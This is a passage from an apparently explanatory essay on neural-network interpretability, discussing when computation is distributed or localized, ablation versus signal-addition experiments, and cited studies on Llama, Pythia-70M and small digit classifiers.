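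What has to be true for such a description to work? There must be many contributions, each of them small, interchangeable for the purpose at hand and only weakly correlated. The earlier formula for correlated estimates of the same quantity gave them all equal weight. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors, the mean squared error becomes

$$\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2$$

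With 100 equal weights and no correlation, this is 0.01. If one component has half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is about 0.25, no better than an equal average of four estimates, so counting components isn't enough. Correlation sets a floor of $\rho$ that adding components can't lower, as when a wildfire correlates the insurer's claims.

Treating the estimates as interchangeable assumes that they all estimate the same quantity. Liu and colleagues make the corresponding assumption in their account of averaging, where the layers' contributions have the same mean but different errors. Whether parts are interchangeable always depends on the purpose. A bed detector and a waterfall detector may be interchangeable for someone predicting overall accuracy, but not for someone who wants to know whether the network can still recognize bedrooms.

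Contributions also have to be small in combination. Each of the four neurons in Llama had almost no effect alone, so they would have passed a test that measured only individual effects.

Some computations that survive damage fail these conditions completely. Suppose a network has to store an answer $Y$ that is 0, 1 or 2. It picks a random number $r$ from the same three and stores

$$X_1 = r,\qquad X_2 = r+Y,\qquad X_3 = r+2Y$$

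keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Any two of these values determine $Y$, so the network can lose any one of them. Yet no single value carries any information about the answer, and the mean of the three is 1 whenever $Y$ is 1 or 2, whatever $r$ is. A description that kept only the average could not tell those two answers apart.

Training can make a network more robust without adding many copies of the same information. In a small digit classifier with five-neuron layers, Gutknecht and colleagues silenced one random neuron of a layer at each training step. After this training, removing a neuron from that layer reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 percent in networks trained without silencing. Their measure of vulnerability fell by a factor of about 100, but redundancy rose only moderately, where redundancy is the number of neurons that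 can each supply a typical piece of information. Much of the added protection therefore seems to have come from combinations of neurons.

### The opposite mistake

Researchers who find a component with a clear role can make the reverse error. They see that a head copies the right name and that removing it changes the answer, and they conclude that the function is located in that head. But other heads may copy the name too, and the answer may have changed for a less interesting reason, such as the loss of a constant that later layers need.

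A recognizable component can also be the last stage of a longer computation. Mueller examined a component that helps Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continue numbered lists by promoting the next number. Earlier researchers had drawn a circuit in which this component had no inputs, because they looked for parts that affect the model's final output. Mueller instead looked for whatever affects the component itself. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, later features detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing sequences. A parallel chain began with commas. The component does what the earlier researchers said it does, but much of the computation happens before it.

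Editing experiments are weak evidence against localization. Mueller cites a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the components with the largest causal effects aren't the best places to change a model's weights. But the experiments with random tickets showed that one can often make an update far from where the computation happens, so this mismatch could occur even if the function were located in one place.

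Better evidence comes from adding a component's signal as well as removing it, which Mueller recommends. Halpern has an example that shows why. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, then

$$\text{fire} = \max(\text{lightning}, \text{match})$$

and if the wood is so wet that both are necessary, the maximum becomes a minimum. When both causes are present and either would do, removing the match changes nothing. But adding a match to a dry forest without lightning starts a fire. In the wet forest, the results are reversed: removing the match prevents the fire, and adding one without lightning does nothing.

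Testing a network both by removing a component and by adding its signal can expose copies that removal alone misses. The case for localization is strong if removing the component destroys a function across varied inputs and adding its signal produces the function where it was absent. But adding the signal shows only that this component can be enough to produce the function. To show that it is the only such component, an experimenter would have to test the other candidates.

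### Averages within groups

A network can be both localized and distributed, but the two arguments assume it must be one or the other. Suppose that 50 neurons estimate one quantity, another 50 estimate a second quantity, and the output is the product of the two averages. If both quantities equal 1 and each neuron's error is independent with variance 1, the mean squared error of the output is about 0.040.

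Removing any one neuron raises the error to 0.041. Removing 50 of the 100 at random nearly always leaves between 18 and 32 in each group, and the error is only about 0.08. Removing one whole group leaves nothing to multiply, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 1.

A researcher who studies this network one neuron at a time will find many small, replaceable contributions, while one who removes whole groups of neurons will find two essential parts. Each result is correct at the scale studied, so the two don't conflict.

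Expendable parts can also contain essential ones. If ten heads estimate the same quantity, and each relies on a single neuron for its input, the network can lose any one head, but a head cannot work without its neuron. When Li and Subramani removed neurons instead of heads and whole MLP layers, they found that real models can likewise look more specialized at a finer scale. One MLP layer can contain neurons that matter for many different tasks.

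The first and last layers of language models behave differently from the rest, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the models may use depth in several ways, with one dominating.

A good description of the network with two groups would have an average for each group and a rule for combining them. A single average over all 100 neurons would mix two different quantities. But the better description requires knowing which neurons belong together, and random removal is a poor way to find out because it removes about the same fraction of each group.
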